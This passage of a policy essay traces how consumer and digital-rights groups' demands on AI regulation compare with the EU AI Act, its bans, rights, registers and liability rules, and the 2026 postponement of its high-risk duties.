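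The proposal also had gaps. BEUC worried that software would correctly classify people as poor and then automatically deny them a service. But a lender has to refuse some people who could not repay, and the paper has no test for telling a justified refusal from an unfair one. A right to an explanation also raises a technical problem. Klöver and Fanta reported that designing algorithms to be explainable can make them less accurate, and Köszegi, the professor of labour science in the group, told them that the subject needed more research. Legislation would not solve that problem, but it would make banks responsible for dealing with it, because a bank that could not explain its software would have to use something simpler.

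### Risk or rights

BEUC and Access Now agreed that the EU needed binding law but disagreed on where it should start. BEUC favoured a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do. "Obviously not all AI uses require the same level of regulation," BEUC told the commissioners. It backed the risk categories of the German Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body to which vzbv belonged. The riskiest systems would face checks such as official approval before reaching the market, and authorities could ban a system as a last resort.

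Access Now called for a rights-based approach in its May 2020 draft response to the White Paper on AI, the Commission's consultation document on future rules (Access Now, 2020). Anyone who wanted to develop or use an AI system, "for all applications in all domains", would first have to show that it did not violate human rights. They would do so in a public human rights impact assessment, which would also determine what safeguards the system needed. Access Now was wary of sorting systems by risk first because of its experience with the GDPR, which lets organisations judge for themselves whether their use of data is risky enough to require an assessment. Organisations can therefore avoid the assessment by overlooking the risk.

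In June 2020 Access Now's *Trust and excellence* summarised its final response, which gave more detail on two demands from the draft. The draft had asked for a public registry of the AI systems that public bodies use. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, a former member of the expert group, now called for EU legislation to require such registers. Public bodies would have to list all their systems, and companies would have to list those that significantly affect people or society. Each entry would give the system's purpose, the logic of its model and the name of its developer. Access Now also expanded its call for bans into a list of eight kinds of use. The list includes three of the four subjects that the red lines subgroup had proposed in 2018 (autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and biometric surveillance in public), but not the fourth, AI that hides that it is AI. The additions include systems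 that decide on their own who gets essential public services, and systems that infer emotions from faces.

In the loan applicant's case, BEUC's approach would make the bank's duties depend on how risky credit scoring was under criteria set by an authority. Under Access Now's approach, the bank would have to publish an assessment and register the software, regardless of its assigned risk level. Another item on Access Now's list would ban predictions of behaviour that significantly affect people and are based on their past behaviour or group membership. The example given is predictive policing, but a credit score also fits the description. Read literally, the ban would cover software that BEUC only wanted to regulate, though Access Now probably did not intend that.

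By June 2020, the two positions were closer than their names suggest. Access Now accepted risk levels as a "secondary mechanism". BEUC (2020), its response to the White Paper, supported a risk-based approach but rejected the Commission's version. The Commission planned to impose new duties only where both the sector and the use were high-risk, with a few exceptions. BEUC called the definition of high risk circular and wanted some basic duties, such as transparency, for all AI. It warned that financial services would fall outside the chosen sectors, so the loan applicant might again go unprotected, although the Commission's possible exceptions included some uses that affect consumer rights. BEUC wanted the same burden of proof as Access Now for one technology, software that claims to read emotions. It wanted companies kept off the market until someone had demonstrated that the practice was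 harmless.

Access Now and BEUC still differed mainly over which of two mistakes to risk. If every system needs an assessment, developers of spam filters and music recommenders must do paperwork that protects hardly anyone. Access Now proposed that national centres of expertise help smaller companies with it. Its draft is also inconsistent, because another passage requires an assessment for systems that pose "any risk" to people's rights, which somebody would have to screen for first. BEUC's approach spares harmless systems most of the burden, but a dangerous system placed in a low category gets only light duties. BEUC tried to limit this risk by having authorities set the criteria and letting others challenge the result.

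### The replies

Smuha, the group's coordinator, argued that law and ethics were "both necessary, neither sufficient". The Ethics Guidelines were one part of a wider framework that included many EU laws already applying to AI, several of which the Commission was reviewing. The group had also recommended considering new binding rules. Smuha said criticism of the Guidelines for being voluntary was "wrongly addressed", because the Commission had asked for a voluntary document and expert groups cannot make law.

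Smuha was right about the group's mandate, and her reply answers critics who blamed the group for not legislating. But it doesn't answer the joint release, which supported the Guidelines and addressed its four demands to the Commission. The release also agreed with her that ethics and law serve different purposes. The remaining disagreement was about urgency. Smuha saw value in "learning rather than rushing", and the Commission was about to let organisations test the group's checklist in practice.

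Bonefeld-Dahl made the same case on behalf of industry in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She said only real-life trials would let the group learn and avoid "unforeseen consequences of policy making". This is a good reason to test detailed rules before writing them into law. But a trial among volunteers reveals little about companies that would never volunteer, and those were the critics' main concern. The Commission also did not need to wait for a trial before mapping existing laws or enforcing them better.

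When the group's mandate ended in July 2020, DIGITALEUROPE went further, announcing in *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) that the group had found European citizens "well protected from potential harm or discrimination". Bonefeld-Dahl was more careful in her own statement, saying "in most cases". The evidence came from workshops on healthcare, manufacturing and government, whose participants thought that existing law, together with the lessons of the Ethics Guidelines, provided a good framework. This evidence consisted of opinions rather than a count of harms, and none of the three sectors includes bank lending.

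The announcement also made the group sound more united than it was. Six weeks earlier BEUC, another member, had written that the existing rules were "not fit for purpose" for the risks of AI. BEUC pointed to a recent Dutch court ruling that a government system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights. Either side could have cited that ruling, since existing law had stopped the system, but only after the authorities had begun using it.

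## How much of what they asked for became EU law?

The critics' main demand in 2019 was a binding law, and the EU now has one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents national governments, on 21 May. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the decision to legislate with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators have issued.

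The more specific demands were less successful. Legislators accepted many of them in part, often with exceptions for police and border authorities. In July 2026 they also postponed until December 2027 several of the rules that the critics cared about most.

### The demands of 2021

In October, BEUC welcomed the Commission's proposal in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) but found it too narrow. It wanted common principles for all AI systems, a longer list of bans, and rights that consumers could use in court. On 30 November, 114 civil society organisations released *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a declaration with nine goals. Its ten drafters included Access Now, ANEC and AlgorithmWatch, which had all held seats on the AI HLEG.

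The declaration called the Act's risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because a system's risk also depends on where and how people use it. But it asked for compulsory impact assessments only for high-risk systems. Access Now had wanted one for every system in 2020, so its position had moved closer to BEUC's.

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. The table compares the main demands with the law in early December 2026.

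| Demand | Law | Main gap | Applies from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | Article 5(1)(c) | Proportionate scoring in a related context | February 2025 | Largely met |
| Ban on biometric identification in public | Article 5(1)(h) | Police exceptions, recorded footage, private users | February 2025 | Partly met |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Article 5(1)(f) | Everywhere except work and education | February 2025 | Partly met |
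| Ban on predicting crimes | Article 5(1)(d) | Predictions that use more than a profile | February 2025 | Partly met |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | None; Article 2(3) excludes military AI | The whole subject | Never | Not met |
| Impact assessments | Article 27 | Most private deployers; no duty to consult those affected | December 2027 | Partly met |
| Public registers | Articles 49 and 71 | Private deployers; police and migration entries are secret | August 2026, on paper | Partly met |
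| Outside checks on high-risk systems | Article 43 | Most systems that are not part of a regulated product | December 2027 in practice | Mostly not met |
| Right to an explanation | Article 86 | No right to object | August 2026, on paper | Partly met |
| Right to complain | Article 85 | No guaranteed investigation | August 2026 | Partly met |
| Collective redress | Article 110 | Consumers only | July 2026 | Met |
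| Compensation for harm | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 | Financial loss alone; discrimination | 9 December 2026 | Partly met |

### The bans and their exceptions

Social scoring is the critics' clearest success among the bans. BEUC and the declaration both wanted the ban to cover private bodies as well as public ones, and it now does. However, under the current wording, as consolidated by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. This resembles the test that replaced the word "never" in the AI HLEG's text in April 2019. A welfare office could still score claimants on their past conduct towards the office if its response was proportionate.

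The ban on facial recognition and similar techniques covers only live identification by police in public places, and it has three exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a threat of terrorism. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. BEUC had wanted a ban "without exceptions" on private companies identifying people in public spaces, but Article 5 leaves this to data protection law.

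Police may also run facial recognition on recorded footage. Legislators reasoned that the extra time before such a search would reduce the harm. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and seven other organisations rejected this in a joint analysis of April 2024, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). They argued that identifying people afterwards is just as invasive, and that the Act "paves the way" for legal live recognition for the first time in the EU. However, police also need a national law that authorises live use.

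BEUC had asked for a ban on emotion recognition with narrow exceptions for health and research. The Act bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so a shop or a border guard may still use it. The Act bans crime prediction only when it is based solely on a person's profile or personality traits, so a police force that adds other evidence can argue that its software is legal. Access Now had also wanted to ban systems that decide on their own who gets essential public services, but the Act treats such systems as high-risk.

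Of the four subjects on the AI HLEG's original list of red lines, the Act does least about autonomous weapons, because it excludes military and national security uses altogether. The joint analysis warned that a government could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. For AI that hides what it is, Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, with an exception for some crime-fighting systems. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement of the transparency rules began on 2 August.

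The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The 2021 declaration did not call for this ban, but it did call for a quick way to add new ones. Legislators never created one and instead added the ninth ban by amending the Act. The whole amendment took less than eight months from proposal to signature, so ordinary legislation can be fairly quick when enough politicians agree.

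### Impact assessments and registers

Article 27 requires some deployers, before using a high-risk system, to assess how it could affect fundamental rights. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank in BEUC's example would have to do an assessment, but an ordinary employer that sorts job applications with AI would not.

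According to the joint analysis, these assessments were unlikely to prevent much harm. Deployers must list the risks and say what they will do if something goes wrong, but they have no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable. In the last stages of the talks, negotiators also removed a requirement to consult outsiders, including the people affected. In 2026 legislators let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, including in the standard questionnaire the Act already provided for. This saves duplicated work, but a questionnaire also makes it easier to treat the assessment as a formality.

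BEUC wanted outside assessors to check high-risk systems as a rule. Under EU law, among systems that are not part of a regulated product, only biometric ones may need such a check. A company that sells credit scoring software, for example, assesses its own compliance.

The register also falls short of what Access Now and AlgorithmWatch proposed in 2020. Providers must register their high-risk systems, and public authorities must register their use of them, but private deployers need not. Police, migration and asylum authorities enter less information, in a section the public cannot see. According to the joint analysis, the risks to human rights are most severe in these areas.

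A provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt. The organisations blamed "heavy industry lobbying" for this option. They noted one safeguard, that the provider would have to explain its decision in the public database. The 2026 amendment removed most of that safeguard by deleting the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the entry for exempt systems.

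Legislators justified the cut as a way to reduce costs for systems that pose no significant risk. Journalists and consumer groups who want to check whether a system poses such a risk can now see only which legal condition the provider relied on, though authorities can still request the provider's full assessment. Credit scoring will probably remain outside this exemption, which excludes systems that profile people.

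### What the refused borrower gained

BEUC had worried that a bank could defeat a borrower's claim under data protection law by having an employee sign the refusal. Article 86 largely solves that problem. Its text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers any decision that significantly affects someone and that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, even if an employee signs it. The borrower can ask what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. BEUC had wanted her to be able to object to the decision or demand a new one, but Article 86 does not give her those rights.

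She can also complain to the authority that supervises the market. The joint analysis criticised the Act for not letting public interest organisations do the same, but that criticism seems mistaken. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain, and an organisation is a legal person. The declaration had also called for such complaints to trigger an investigation, which the Act does not guarantee.

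BEUC had more success on collective redress. In 2021 it asked legislators to add the AI Act to the list of laws under which consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group. Article 110 of the Act does this and has applied since 27 July 2026.

The right to an explanation and the right to complain have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that its scoring software is not yet legally high-risk and that it owes no explanation. Even then, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by August 2030, but private companies have no such deadline. On a literal reading, a bank that keeps its old software could refuse to give Article 86 explanations for years.

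### Liability

The AI Act gives people no right to compensation, although BEUC had asked for one that covered financial and other harm. The Commission dealt with liability in two separate proposals in September 2022, and only one became law.

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect, a court can presume it. This is a substantial gain for consumers, but the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help a borrower who was wrongly refused a loan.

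The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to claim under national law for other kinds of harm, including discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and could have presumed a link between a company's fault and the harm. BEUC thought the proposal too weak because claimants would still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. BEUC therefore got most of what it wanted for defective products but very little for unfair decisions, the main subject of its 2019 paper on AI rights.

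### The postponement of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delayed the main duties for systems on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

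Legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise companies. Applying the rules on time would therefore have cost companies more than expected. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) described the aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

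The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The bodies missed both dates, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. But the Act allows ways to comply without harmonised standards, and the postponement puts the burden of the delay on the people affected by these systems, who did not cause it.

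Others criticised the amendment for doing too little for companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time. Neither side got a change in the Act's basic design.

The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement, which BEUC had called for in 2021. The Commission's AI Office can now inspect companies' premises, demand access to their systems and impose fines. Its new powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee most banks and employers.

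### Industry's weight in later bodies

The complaint that industry held too many seats also returned, this time about the standards organisations that fill in the details of the law. The declaration of 2021 described them as "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors". Both the declaration and BEUC demanded that they settle only technical matters. Deciding which kinds of bias a system may have, for example, is a legal and political choice.

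In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, put civil society's share of the European committee on AI standards at 9 per cent, close to civil society's share of the AI HLEG's first member list. Seats matter more on the standards committee, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The small share does not prove that industry caused the delays, and companies that wanted legal certainty had reasons to want the standards sooner.

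In April 2025 the same group and the German organisation LobbyControl complained about the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Hundreds of participants could comment, but the model developers had their own workshops with the experts writing the code. Some separate contact was reasonable, since the code sets out how those companies should meet their duties. Still, it let them argue their case in a way that most other participants could not.

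The Act contains a partial remedy in Article 67, which provides for an advisory forum with a balance between commercial and non-commercial members. This is a firmer rule than the AI HLEG had. The Act's governance chapter has applied since August 2025, but the forum was still overdue in April 2026. By then the drafting of the code was over, and Parliament and the Council were negotiating the Omnibus.

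### Did the criticism cause any of this?

The organisations claim some of the credit. In their joint analysis they wrote that they had "successfully convinced" the EU institutions of the need for impact assessments, and had persuaded them to make deployers as well as providers register. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC writes that it "successfully called for" the right to an explanation. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because campaigning organisations have an interest in presenting results to their members and funders.

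Comparing the texts gives better evidence. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no fundamental rights impact assessment, no registration by deployers and no ban on emotion recognition or crime prediction. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that it also lacked individual rights and remedies. The declaration of November 2021 called for all of these, and the Act of 2024 has some version of each. The order of events fits the organisations' account, and the demands were so specific that coincidence is unlikely to explain every match.

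But the organisations were not the only ones asking for these changes. The EU's data protection authorities had already recommended a ban on emotion recognition, as BEUC acknowledged in its 2021 paper. Parliament had its own political reasons to strengthen the proposal, and the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023 included impact assessments and a right to an explanation. The organisations probably influenced the Act mainly by supplying arguments and wording to already sympathetic members of Parliament. That would explain why they lost most often on policing and migration, where national governments had strong interests and as much say as Parliament in the final text.

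They can claim less credit for the existence of the law. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before BEUC published its list of consumer rights and Access Now published its list of bans. Their April 2019 demand for binding rules came before her promise, but many others were making it too.

Most of the successful demands came from campaigns that began after the AI HLEG had finished its work, so the organisations' seats in the group contributed little to them. The most likely exception is the ban on social scoring, which the group recommended in June 2019 and the Commission included in some form in its first proposal. The gains did little to satisfy Access Now, which called the final Act "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement" in the headline of its press release.
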